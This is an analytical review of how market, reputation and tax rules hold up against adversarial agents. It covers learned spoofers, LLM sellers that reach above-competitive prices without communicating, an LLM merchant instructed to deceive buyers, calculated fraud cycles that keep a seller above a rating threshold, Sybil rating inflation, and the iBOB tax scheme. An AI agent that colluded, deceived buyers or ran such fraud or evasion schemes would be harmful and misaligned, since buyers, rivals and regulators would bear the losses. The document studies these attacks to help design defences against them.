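The fast traders kept following the order book no matter how much they lost. Real ones would probably change their strategy or leave, so the dollar figures are weak evidence of what spoofing would earn elsewhere.

### Manipulators that adapt to detection

Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, set two networks against each other. The first rewrites a known manipulator's orders to resemble those of a market maker, a trader who constantly offers both to buy and to sell. The second tries to distinguish the rewritten orders from those of real market makers. A market simulator then checks whether the disguised orders still manipulate the price. Without that check, the first network could escape detection by producing ordinary market-making orders that no longer manipulate the price.

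Some of the resulting orders closely followed the market maker's pattern and looked nothing like the original manipulation. Because the system starts from a known strategy, it shows how a manipulator might hide that strategy, but not how a manipulator might discover one. It is mainly useful for supplying a detector with disguises that nobody has written by hand. Byrd's detector had no such examples.

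Changing an exchange's rules can make detecting manipulation less important. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018), in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, propose hiding part of the order book to reduce a spoofer's influence over what others see. They also designed spoofers that probe for the hidden information, and found that the effort and risk outweighed the gains. But they designed these spoofers by hand, and a learned one might probe with less effort or risk.

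### Benchmarks and social media

Traders can profit from manipulating a financial benchmark even if they lose money on every trade they use to move it. A benchmark is a published figure, calculated from market prices, that determines payments on other contracts. Suppose a trader loses $1,000 on trades that push a benchmark up by one cent, and holds a contract that pays $10,000 for each cent the benchmark rises. The trader gains $9,000 overall, at the expense of the other party to the contract.

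*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019) simulated benchmark manipulation with traders that all followed simple scripted strategies. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added manipulators trained by deep reinforcement learning. In both studies, the manipulator earned less in the market, as did the other traders taken together, but the manipulator's gain from the benchmark more than made up for its loss. A test that counted only trading profits would discard this strategy as a failure, so the adversary's payoff has to include everything it owns that depends on the mechanism's output.

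A trader can also influence other traders through what it writes. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), a learning trader decided about every 30 seconds how much stock to buy or sell and picked a mood score between −1 and 1. A program turned the score into a description, such as "extremely negative", and a small language model wrote a social media post in that mood. Another trader read a sample of posts about once a minute, judged whether they were mostly positive or negative, and traded accordingly. The rest of the market was a replay of real Nasdaq orders for nine securities over five days.

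The learner's only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what the second number did. It made an average of about $533 a day when it couldn't post and $803 when it could, an increase of 50%. Profits rose for seven of the nine securities.

Byrd concludes that the learner was manipulating its reader, but the evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. The reader's average loss grew by only about $2.50 a day, so nearly all of the learner's extra $270 must have come from the replayed orders, which can't react to anything. Daily results also varied by $1,500 or more for most securities, and each security had about 20 trials. If the trials were independent, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of nearly $200, so chance could plausibly explain it.

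The learner also trained and traded on the same hour of data. In an earlier test without the reader, the learner's average profit on later, unseen data was only $20. A useful control would be a learner that posts with a random mood, because any profit above that control's would have to come from choosing the mood well.

### Built to attack or merely seeking profit

The misreporter inside RegretNet and the network that disguises manipulation were built to attack. The opponent in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* was too. It represents everyone who might profit at a market maker's expense, and it helps to train a more cautious market maker. Byrd's two learners simply sought profit, and any harm they did was a by-product.

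A purpose-built attacker is better for estimating how large a loss the rules allow, because it searches only for ways to cause one. An ordinary profit-seeker gives a better idea of what will happen when nobody intends harm. If it finds an exploit with a simple algorithm and ten days of practice, the designer should expect others to find it too. Failing to find one doesn't show that the rules are safe, since the agent may just have settled for an easier way to make money.

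The US ban on spoofing depends on intent, and under the regulator's guidance reckless trading is not a violation. Byrd points out that a program that learned to spoof by accident might therefore break no rule, even though it would affect other traders in the same way as deliberate spoofing. A rule for AI traders would probably work better if it defined spoofing by the pattern of orders and their effect.

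### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Price collusion raises the same problem, because competition law generally looks for an agreement, and sellers can keep prices high without one. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price every day, and earn these profits:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges high** | 8 | 2 |
| **Seller charges low** | 12 | 5 |

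On any single day the low price earns more, whatever the rival does, so competing sellers both choose it and earn 5 each. If each seller instead answers a price cut with two days of low prices before returning to the high one, cutting the price gains 4 today and loses 3 on each of the next two days. For a seller who values each day at 0.95 of the day before, that loss is worth 3 × (0.95 + 0.9025), or about 5.6, so cutting no longer pays. One day of punishment would cost only 2.85, which is too little to deter a cut.

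Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that Q-learning programs can learn such strategies. Their sellers saw only the previous round's prices, could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. To check that this wasn't a failure to learn how to compete, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

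Critics object that the pricing programs take far too long to train. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, and at one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take nearly 1,400 years. A firm could train its program in a simulator first, but the program would then face rivals trained elsewhere. The laser-tag agents that Lanctot and colleagues trained in pairs scored much lower when they swapped partners, and pricing programs might also do worse against unfamiliar rivals.

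The sellers' learning algorithm also affects prices in these simulations. A standard Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* that prices were much closer to the competitive level when the program also worked out what its other prices would have earned. A tester who tries only one algorithm therefore can't separate its effect on prices from that of the market's rules.

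Language models weaken the objection about time, because their training already gives them some knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing sellers. The models reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, with no training on the task. Small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went, even though neither version mentioned collusion. An auditor who reads a seller's instructions might therefore find nothing suspicious.

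Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, put language-model sellers in a market where buyers and sellers both post offers. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other directly, and the tendency to collude varied from model to model. Banning messages would remove one route to collusion, but Calvano's sellers colluded without exchanging any.

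*Institutional AI* (2026) tests penalties on sellers that are language models. The sellers choose how much to produce, so they can raise the price by holding back supply or dividing the market between them. A public governance graph lists the standings a seller can have, the penalty for each, the evidence that moves a seller from one to another, and the way back to good standing. A separate program watches the market, applies the graph and records every decision in a log that nobody can alter.

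The study compared this system with two alternatives, no rules and a written ban on collusion in the sellers' instructions, using 90 runs per condition. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with the graph. The written ban made no reliable difference and, unlike a penalty, does not change how much sellers earn by colluding.

These sellers were ordinary profit-seekers, none of them trained to beat the graph. Because the rules are published, honest sellers know exactly what to avoid, but an adversary also knows which evidence triggers a penalty. The next test would freeze the graph and reward a group of sellers for their joint profit after penalties, to see whether they can coordinate without doing anything the monitoring program counts as evidence.

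## Reputation systems

Few markets have a monitor that sees every trade, so most depend on buyers to report how earlier sales went. A reputation system turns these reports into a score and shows it to the next buyer. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (Gaur, Sharma and Bedi, 2013) describes how eBay subtracted a trader's negative ratings from the positive ones, counting each rater only once, and how Amazon averaged its reviewers' stars.

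Researchers often use a third version, the beta score. For a seller with *s* honest sales and *f* frauds on record:

score = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

A new seller starts with a score of 1/2, and one honest sale raises it to 2/3. The score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A seller with three honest sales scores 0.8, and so does a seller with 79 honest sales and 19 frauds. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) therefore also records an uncertainty of 2/(*s* + *f* + 2), where *s* is the number of honest sales and *f* the number of frauds. The uncertainty is 0.4 for the first of these sellers and 0.02 for the second.

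A good reputation score brings a seller more business when buyers refuse sellers below some minimum score, or when a marketplace lists the best-rated sellers first. This gives sellers a reason to fake good scores, and a seller with a good score has more buyers to cheat.

### Six attacks on ratings

| Attack | What the cheat does |
|---|---|
| Ballot stuffing | Has accomplices give it good ratings |
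| Badmouthing | Has accomplices give its rivals bad ratings |
| Value imbalance | Earns good ratings on small sales, then cheats on a large one |
| Reputation lag | Keeps cheating until the first bad rating appears |
| Whitewashing | Drops an account with a bad record and opens a new one |
| Sybil identities | Runs several accounts that look independent |

Ballot stuffing and badmouthing use false ratings. Value imbalance works because a simple count of ratings gives a $5 sale the same weight as a $5,000 one, and reputation lag works because a buyer who pays in advance may wait days before realising that nothing is coming. Both work even when every rating is true. Whitewashing and Sybil identities need only accounts that are easy to create, and the latter can also submit the false ratings for ballot stuffing and badmouthing.

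Cheats can combine these attacks. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (Zhang, 2012) mentions three men who gave one another good ratings and later sold a fake painting for a very high price. A seller that plans to leave the market can cheat everyone before it goes, because it will never need its score again. Zhang calls this an extremely difficult problem that affects most reputation systems.

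### The most profitable rate of fraud

Suppose buyers use the beta score and accept only sellers with at least 0.8. A seller then needs:

*s* + 1 ≥ 0.8 × (*s* + *f* + 2), which simplifies to *s* ≥ 4*f* + 3

Suppose the marketplace gives each new seller three trial sales, since a seller needs three honest sales to qualify. After that, every fraud requires four more honest sales. If an honest sale earns 1 and a fraud earns 10, four honest sales and one fraud earn 14, while five honest sales earn 5.

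A profit-seeking learner would settle into this cycle. Suppose a seller has a score of exactly 0.8 and values each sale at 0.95 times the one before. Cheating immediately earns it 10 but loses it all its buyers. Staying honest forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, while making four honest sales before each fraud is worth about 52.

The learner also has no reason to wait longer than it must. After the fourth honest sale, cheating straight away is worth 59.8, and making one more honest sale first is worth 57.8. A Q-learning seller that tracks its record would therefore learn to cheat as soon as it could do so without its score dropping below the level buyers consider safe, and not before. It would defraud one buyer in five, and buyers would always consider its score safe.

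The obvious response is to raise the minimum score. In the last column of the next table, 5% of honest sales are assumed to receive a mistaken complaint.

| Minimum score | Honest sales needed to qualify | Further honest sales per fraud | Cheat's income per sale | Honest newcomers with a complaint by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 4 | 2.80 | 14% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 1.90 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 18 | 19 | 1.45 | 60% |

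Raising the minimum makes fraud rarer, but cheating still pays more than the 1 per sale that an honest seller earns. The strictest rule also hurts honest sellers, because most newcomers would have a complaint on record before they qualified, and each complaint would take another 19 honest sales to offset.

Weighting ratings by value doesn't remove the incentive to defraud either. If a fraud counts ten times as much as an honest sale, the seller needs 40 honest sales to offset it. The seller then earns 50 from 41 sales, while an honest seller earns 41.

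A seller can also exploit a long record of honest sales. After 1,000 honest sales, it can commit 250 frauds in a row before its score drops below 0.8. Giving old ratings less weight would prevent this, but it would also make a cheat's past frauds count for less over time.

Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved a similar result for published trust models. An agent that alternates between cooperating and cheating can choose a cycle that works indefinitely against four of the models, but no single cycle works forever against a fifth, AER. They derived these attackers mathematically rather than learning them or guessing how cheats behave.

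### Scripted cheats in the early testbeds

For years, researchers mostly tested reputation systems against weak opponents. In a 2008 abstract for the University of Waterloo's *AI seminar*, Reid Kerr noted that the usual test used simple agents that cheat at random, and asked whether a motivated attacker could defeat the same systems.

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested several well-known reputation systems against cheating sellers in a simulated marketplace. The cheats, all scripted, exploited weaknesses such as reputation lag, value imbalance and whitewashing. A cheating seller shipped nothing, so fraud cost it nothing, and the buyer found out only after a delay. According to Zhang, cheats that combined several attacks defeated every system tested.

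In a second paper, Kerr and Cohen (2009) turned their simulation into a general testbed. The main alternative at the time was ART, a competition platform less suited to testing reputation systems individually.

Zhang built another testbed to study dishonest raters and used it to test four trust models against six attacks that Zhang had scripted. The attackers included raters that behaved honestly at first to gain credibility. None of the four models withstood all six attacks. Zhang then combined models in pairs, so that one gave less weight to untrustworthy raters and the other filtered out ratings that still looked unfair. Most of these pairs withstood all six attacks, but Zhang did not test them against any others.

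Yang, Sun and colleagues (2009) collected unfair ratings from real people through a public contest, the Rating Challenge. None of these studies used a learned attacker.

### Agent Bazaar

In Karten, Crow and Jin's *Agent Bazaar* (2026), language models trade used cars for 50 rounds, twelve as sellers and twelve as buyers. A buyer sees up to five listings at a time, each with a description, a price and the seller's score, but learns a car's true quality only after buying it. The score is the share of the last ten votes the seller received that were positive.

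One fraudster controls several of the twelve seller accounts. It sells only cars in poor condition, each worth $5,000 to a buyer, but advertises them as being in better condition. It uses a different writing style for each account. A buyer who pays $42,500 for a car advertised as mint loses $37,500. When an account's score falls below 0.3, the fraudster drops it and opens a new one with a score of 0.8. A language model writes the listings, but the account replacement is scripted.

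The fraudster took less than 5% of the market's revenue when it controlled 3 of the 12 accounts, and between 10% and 17% when it controlled 9, depending on the buyer model. The buyers in these runs were Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4, with no special training. They kept the fraudster's share of revenue far below its 75% share of the accounts, partly by buying less. Bids fell from about ten per round to six, so part of the damage was lost trade.

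The fraudster could probably have taken more. Its scripted rule kept accounts trading after their scores had sunk to between 0.4 and 0.5, although a free replacement would have started at 0.8. A fraudster trained for profit would have reason to replace accounts sooner, or to mix in honest sales as in the earlier example. The 10% to 17% figure is therefore better read as a lower bound on what nine accounts could take.

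In a separate experiment, Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a buyer, the small model Qwen 3.5 9B, to spot fraudulent listings. They raised the number of fraudulent accounts from three to about seven as the model improved. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, with a fraudulent purchase rate of 11%. The fraudster did not adapt to the trained buyer.

### Ratings on three blockchains

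Since January 2026, AI agents have been able to register on the Ethereum blockchain under the ERC-8004 standard. Anyone except a registered agent's owner or operators can rate it, and raters don't have to prove that they ever used the agent. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every rating up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

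To find Sybil identities, they traced where each reviewer's account got its first money and flagged groups of accounts with a common source. They then removed the ratings from flagged accounts and recalculated the scores. The last column covers only agents that had ratings from both flagged and unflagged accounts.

| Blockchain | Ratings | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents left with no ratings | Median change in score |
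|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 73.5% | 15.8% | −11.0 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 59.2% | 77.9% | +9.1 |
| Base | 122,798 | 90.6% | 86.8% | +0.2 |

Rating inflation on Ethereum was greatest among agents that offered a working description and at least one service, the agents a customer would be most likely to hire. Flagged reviewers had rated 205 of these agents. Removing the flagged ratings left 61 agents with no ratings and lowered the median score of the other 144 by 15.9 points. On BNB Smart Chain, removing flagged ratings raised the median score, so those ratings did not generally work as ballot stuffing.

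These figures are uncertain because a common source of money doesn't prove common control. A currency exchange, for example, may send first funds to many unrelated customers. But the behaviour of some groups is hard to explain innocently. One operator on Base funded 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts made no transactions afterwards.

The ratings also use different scales. A 1 can mean that an agent is reachable, while a 100 can be a top mark for quality. Some of the 15.9-point fall could therefore come from averaging ratings that are not comparable.

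The evidence that manipulation is cheap doesn't depend on identifying the culprits. The registry's summary is a plain average, and it accepts values as large as 10^38. If an agent has *n* ratings with average *m*, a single rating can move the average to any target *T* by taking the value:

(*n* + 1) × *T* − *n* × *m*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would cut its average to zero. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, the median agent would need only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90. Posting a rating typically cost $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum.

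Attackers did not yet have much to steal, since the median Base agent with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace had received $0.70. The researchers also did not measure whether false ratings changed what anybody bought.

The field data point to fake reviewers as a threat, whereas the threat in Agent Bazaar is fake sellers. In the simulation, only a buyer that has bought a car can rate its seller, so honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores while the fraudster's scores fell. On the blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Even claimed evidence meant little because nobody checked it, and on Base 92.6% of the ratings that cited a payment came from flagged reviewers. A test of an open registry should therefore give the adversary both fake reviewers and fake sellers.

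### The price of a top rank

Payments are harder to fake than opinions if the money goes to someone else. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used this in *Anduin* to rank services without ratings. They collected data on 66 million payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software agents pay for online services automatically. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Suppose a buyer already pays a weather service, and another customer pays both the weather service and a new map service. That customer's payments create a path from the buyer to the map service. Each payment link along the path can carry a limited amount of trust, based on the money that has passed through it. The map service's rating is the most trust that can reach it over all such paths.

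A fraudster that owns the map service can create a fake account to act as the other customer. Payments between that account and the map service cost the fraudster only transaction fees, but to connect them to the buyer it must also pay the weather service, and it can't recover that money. Ramji and colleagues proved that the fraudster's rating cannot exceed what it spends at outside services, however many accounts it opens.

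They calculated ratings from 24.4 million payments made over 90 days and tested them on 813 buyers who later tried a new service. The accuracy column shows how often a method ranked that service first. The other columns show the least a fraudster would have to spend to reach a given rank with all 813 buyers.

| Ranking method | Accuracy | Cost of first place | Cost of the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
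| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin's best method | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin's method was about as accurate as counting shared customers but cost 23 times as much to manipulate. Ranking services by their total number of customers costs even more to manipulate for first place, where a fraudster would have to outdo one extremely popular service, and for the top five. But it is cheaper to manipulate than Anduin's method for the top ten or the top 25.

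Ramji and colleagues calculated these costs for the cheapest attack on a fixed record of payments, without scripting or training an attacker. For this kind of attack, the calculation gives a better guarantee than a training run, which might miss the cheapest option.

Whether $8,259 would deter a fraudster depends on what first place is worth. That sum is 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in 90 days, so a fraudster that captured all their spending would recover it in 18 days. Taking first place with only the largest buyer would cost $291, about two days of that buyer's spending.

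The proof also assumes that the fraudster owns none of the services the buyer already uses. A fraudster could run an honest weather service for a few months and then use it to promote a fraudulent map service. The fraudster would make the necessary payments to its own weather service, so they would cost it only the fees.

### Identity costs

Whitewashing earns more than the fraud cycle if accounts are free. In the beta-score example, a seller can complete its three trial sales honestly, cheat the fourth buyer and then open a new account. It earns 13 from every four sales, or 3.25 per sale, compared with 2.80 for a seller that keeps one account and cheats one buyer in five.

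A fee for opening an account makes whitewashing less profitable. If the fee is above 1.8, the whitewasher earns more by keeping its account and cheating one buyer in five. If the fee is above 9, which is the extra profit from a single fraud, whitewashing earns less than honesty. Honest newcomers pay the same fee, and need nine sales to earn back a fee of 9. If the first bad rating appears only after ten frauds, the fee has to exceed 90 to make whitewashing earn less than honesty, so faster ratings would allow a much lower fee.

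The other way to discourage new identities is to distrust them. Prost's rule is that a new account must be worth less than a damaged one. Agent Bazaar breaks this rule by starting replacement accounts with a reputation of 0.8, well above the 0.4 to 0.5 of the accounts that had cheated. Starting every account at 0.3 would remove most of the benefit of whitewashing, but it would also give honest newcomers a low reputation.

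Prost cites work by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showing that this burden on newcomers is unavoidable as long as people can replace their identities cheaply. As an alternative, Friedman and Resnick propose giving people free identities that they can't replace. Somebody then has to ensure that each person gets only one, which is difficult in a market that anyone can join anonymously.

A stake burdens an honest seller less than a fee because the seller eventually gets it back. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a seller that can stay honest or use its reputation to commit one fraud and then start again. A better reputation brings in more business, which makes honesty more valuable but also increases what a fraud can take. The attacker is theoretical and always makes the most profitable choice. In the model, a stake that grows with the seller's business discourages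 fraud, but it can also make honest work more expensive because the seller has to tie up money.

### Graph-based trust

A network of payments or trust can limit a fraudster without charging for accounts. Anduin does this with past payments, so honest sellers pay nothing extra. However, a new buyer gets no recommendations until it has paid somebody, and a new service gets no rating until it wins a customer that also pays one of the buyer's existing services. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved services, which requires somebody to approve them.

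*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a trust network to limit losses directly. Each agent sets how much it trusts others, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. The payment reserves that trust. Good feedback releases it, and bad feedback permanently uses it up. If honest agents are connected to a fraudster's accounts by only two links, each with a limit of 10, they can have at most 20 at risk at any time, however many accounts the fraudster creates. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, but the attackers followed set patterns and did not learn.

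In AgentValve, a new seller pays a fee to get its first link from an established, trusted agent. After that, approving an ordinary payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21. That may be reasonable for a $50 purchase, but it is 4 to 21 times the one-cent median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data.

### Penalties

Harsher penalties make fraud less profitable, but they also punish honest sellers for mistaken complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for markets where the platform sees only complaints and can't check which are justified. If *r* is a seller's reputation, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of its buyers who complain:

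penalty = *c* × (1 + *λr*) × (the amount by which *D* exceeds *τ*, or zero)

Here *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty. The allowance *τ* excludes the complaints that even an honest seller would get. In the simulation, satisfied buyers complained by mistake 5% of the time, and the penalty began at a complaint rate of 7.5%. The factor *λ* makes the penalty harsher for well-rated sellers, whose false claims attract fewer complaints because buyers trust them.

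In a simulated market of language-model merchants, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, 96% under the beta score, and 91% under a flat penalty with no allowance. These averages do not show how newcomers would fare. A newcomer with one mistaken complaint in three sales has a complaint rate of 33%, far above the allowance. A platform would therefore have to wait for more sales or forgive more complaints at the start, and a whitewasher could exploit either concession.

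Yang and colleagues told one merchant, played by a language model, to invent as many product features as it could without exceeding the allowance, rather than training an attacker. They calculated that a perfectly rational liar would mislead 2.3% of buyers and never be penalized. The language model misled between 24% and 35%, which ruined its reputation. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that the rule resists gaming, but the simulated merchants couldn't reopen under a new name. Where merchants can easily open new accounts, the language model's strategy could be more profitable than the rational liar's.

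### Several independent signals

A marketplace can also combine several signals, such as ratings, payments and endorsements from other communities. If it averages them, a cheat can make up for a poor payment record with fake ratings. Prost proposes using the lowest signal instead, so that a cheat has to raise all of them. The idea comes from HIV treatment, where a mutation that makes the virus resistant to one drug leaves it exposed to the others.

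The comparison also shows that taking the lowest signal gives no protection if one trick raises every signal by more than it costs. For example, fake accounts can supply both ratings and a large customer count, so those two signals are effectively one. Payments to outside services would be a better second signal because the cheat can't recover the money.

Prost tested the idea on synthetic data with scripted attacks. Networks of fake accounts, groups that praised one another and floods of generated papers all lost rank once they grew beyond a small size. But rank also became a poorer guide to quality among honest accounts. Newcomers are likely to suffer most, because a seller with excellent first reviews but no payment history would rank as if it had no reviews.

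## Tax schemes and audit rules

Tax authorities can inspect a taxpayer's accounts instead of relying on ratings. They can inspect only a few, though, so they need rules for choosing which ones, and tax advisers design schemes to get past those rules. After the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) disallowed a tax shelter called Distressed Asset Debt, a nearly identical one soon appeared that used trusts instead of partnerships (Rosen, Hemberg and colleagues, *Computer Aided Tax Evasion Policy Analysis*, 2015).

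Rosen and colleagues compare these schemes to a trick that children play in queues. Under the "no backsies" rule, a child may let a friend in ahead of them but not behind them, so that the child who does the favour also waits longer. To get round the rule, the child lets the friend in ahead, leaves the queue, and is then let back in ahead of the friend. Each step is allowed, but together they put the friend behind the child, which the rule forbids.

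A tester has to search for combinations of steps to find loopholes like this. *Modeling tax evasion with genetic algorithms* (Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues, 2015) evolved sequences of transactions, favouring those that saved the most tax for the lowest expected penalty. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) evolved the audit rules as well, in a system called STEALTH (Simulating Tax Evasion and Law Through Heuristics).

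### The iBOB scheme

Hemberg and colleagues tested STEALTH on a known tax scheme called iBOB (Installment Sale Bogus Optional Basis). The scheme exploits the rules about an asset's basis, which is roughly what the owner paid for it. The taxable gain on a sale is the sale price minus the basis, so a higher basis means less tax.

A partnership pays no tax and passes its gains on to its partners. When someone buys a share, the partnership can elect to raise the buyer's basis in its assets to match the price paid. This spares an honest buyer from paying tax on gains that arose before the purchase.

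In the paper's example, Mr Jones owns 99% of both JonesCo and FamilyTrust. JonesCo owns 99% of NewCo, which owns a hotel worth 200. Ignoring the 1% of JonesCo that belongs to someone else, the scheme works like this:

| Step | Jones's share of the hotel's price | His share of the basis | Taxable gain on a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scheme | 198 | 119 | 79 |
| FamilyTrust buys JonesCo's share of NewCo with a promissory note for 198 | 198 | 198 | 0 |
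| NewCo sells the hotel to Mr Brown for 200 | 198 | 198 | 0 |

FamilyTrust never intends to pay the note. Tax on the sale of the partnership share is due only when payments are made, so this tax never falls due either. Each transaction appears to comply with the law, but the authorities can disallow the whole scheme because it has no business purpose apart from avoiding tax.

### How STEALTH searches

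STEALTH evolves a population of schemes against a population of audit score sheets:

1. A grammar of the kind described earlier produces a sequence of transactions, in each of which two parties exchange two assets. To choose among the grammar's options, the program divides the next number in a candidate's list by the number of options and uses the remainder. With five parties to choose from, 11 leaves a remainder of 1, which selects NewCo, and 10 leaves 0, which selects Mr Brown.
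2. A simulator checks that each exchange is possible, for instance that the parties own what they are giving away. It then transfers the assets, adjusts their bases under partnership tax law and calculates the taxable gain or loss.
3. A score sheet assigns a weight to each kind of suspicious event. The program multiplies each weight by the number of times the event occurs and adds up the results to get the audit score.
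4. Each scheme meets half of the score sheets, and each score sheet meets half of the schemes. The fittest candidates on both sides supply the next generation.

If *d* is the deductible loss that a scheme produces and *s* is its audit score, then:

scheme's fitness = *d* × (1 − *s*)

score sheet's fitness = −*d* × (1 − *s*)

Hemberg and colleagues interpret *s* as the likelihood of an audit, although it can exceed 1 if a suspicious event occurs several times. They also count a taxable gain as a negative loss. Under that definition, iBOB would have a fitness of zero at any audit score, because it only reduces a gain to zero. The calculations below therefore treat the 79 of gain that iBOB cancels as its deductible loss.

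The weights on a score sheet must add up to 1 to represent the auditor's limited resources, since more attention to one kind of event leaves less for the others. The events come from public tax rules. For example, Hemberg and colleagues broke a 2004 change in partnership law into three observable events, one of which was a built-in loss of more than $250,000. A sheet with a weight for each event and each combination of events needs seven weights for three events and 1,023 for ten.

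### Results with and without an audit item for iBOB

Hemberg and colleagues ran each of their three main experiments 100 times, with 100 schemes, 100 score sheets and 100 generations per run. The three experiments differed only in what the score sheets could detect.

| Score sheet | Result |
|---|---|
| Three items, none of which detects iBOB | 34% of runs found iBOB |
| The same three items and one for iBOB | iBOB did not take over |
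| All four items, with the lowest weight always set to zero | Schemes and score sheets oscillated |

In the first experiment, one of the three score sheet items covered exchanges of the hotel for a promissory note. The other two covered deals between a party and something it owned, directly or through another entity. iBOB avoids all three because the note buys a partnership share instead of the hotel, and neither JonesCo nor FamilyTrust owns the other. The score sheets first came to catch the more obvious schemes, and iBOB then spread because none of the items could detect it.

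Most runs that missed iBOB got stuck on a scheme that the score sheets could already detect, while others kept switching between schemes. Hemberg and colleagues expect that more generations would lead most runs to iBOB. At the reported rate, a tester would need eight independent runs to have a 95% chance of finding iBOB.

Adding an item for iBOB stopped it from spreading. On average, the four weights stayed at their starting value of 0.25, so the protection seems to have come from the new item rather than from evolution. Under the published formula, an item with a weight of 0.25 removes only a quarter of a scheme's value, so iBOB lost its advantage over other schemes but would probably still have been profitable.

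In the third experiment, each score sheet always missed at least one kind of scheme. A scheme that most sheets ignored spread quickly, the sheets slowly shifted weight towards it, and another scheme took its place. Hemberg and colleagues compare this to the contest between real auditors and tax advisers. But they added the zero weight to keep the oscillation going, so the experiment can't show that real enforcement has to oscillate.

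Another test of STEALTH used a longer chain of ownership, with two more partnerships between NewCo and the hotel. Buying a share of the partnership that directly owned the hotel still removed the taxable gain. Buying a share further up the chain did not, because the election changes the basis only of assets held by the partnership whose share is sold. All 100 runs found the purchase that avoided tax rather than the one that did not.

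This test used populations of 500 instead of 100 and kept the audit weights fixed. Either change could have helped, so the perfect result does not show that longer chains make iBOB easier to find.

### Spreading a limited audit budget

The limit on the weights matters even without evolution. Suppose four schemes each save 79, and each triggers a different item on the score sheet. If the auditor puts all the weight on one item, the other three schemes keep their full value. The auditor does best by giving each item a weight of 0.25, which leaves every scheme worth 79 × 0.75, or about 59. If some schemes save more than others, the auditor should put more weight on the items that those schemes trigger, for the same reason that the inspector in the two-site game checked the valuable site more often.

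In STEALTH's formula, taxpayers who are caught lose the deduction but pay no fine, so a scheme pays at any audit score below 1. If there is also a fine *F*, the expected gain from a scheme is:

*d* × (1 − *s*) − *F* × *s*

At an audit score of 0.25, the fine must be more than three times the saving to make the scheme unprofitable. If the auditor spreads the same budget over ten kinds of scheme, each has a score of 0.1 and the fine must be more than nine times the saving. A regulator that keeps adding items to a checklist without adding staff would therefore need ever larger fines.

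The same calculation suggests a way to stop the oscillation in the third experiment. An authority that had to ignore one of four items could pick that item at random each year and divide the weight equally among the other three. Each item's weight would then average 0.25, as if the authority covered all four equally. Like the inspector, it could publish the odds as long as it kept each year's choice secret.

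### Rediscovery and later tests

Hemberg and colleagues already knew about iBOB, and their grammar contained everything the scheme needed, including FamilyTrust, the promissory note and the partnership shares. STEALTH rediscovered the scheme by combining these parts. It also found a variant with a longer ownership chain, which the researchers had predicted.

The search space was also small. The grammar allows 5 × 5 pairs of parties and 10 × 10 pairs of assets, or 2,500 transactions, many of them impossible. iBOB takes only two transactions, so a program that checked all 6.25 million ordered pairs would be certain to find it. A scheme with four transactions would have about 39 trillion possible sequences, and a tester would need a search like STEALTH's. Hemberg and colleagues acknowledge that they had to restrict the grammar to get good results.

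The title of MIT CSAIL's announcement of STEALTH, *Tax evading corporations watch out our AI knows what youre doing*, overstates what the system can do. STEALTH uses no taxpayer data, so it can't identify a scheme that any real corporation is using. In the announcement, Rosen likens the tax code to a calculator. The comparison fits the simulator, which has no judge to decide whether a deal had a genuine business purpose, so a scheme that succeeds in the simulation might fail in court.

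Hemberg and colleagues planned to compare STEALTH's schemes with tax returns and to ask experts about them, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Tax avoidance among large complex partnerships in the United States* (2025) reviews separate research on real partnerships. That research could help a tester choose realistic ownership structures, but it doesn't test whether STEALTH can predict new schemes.

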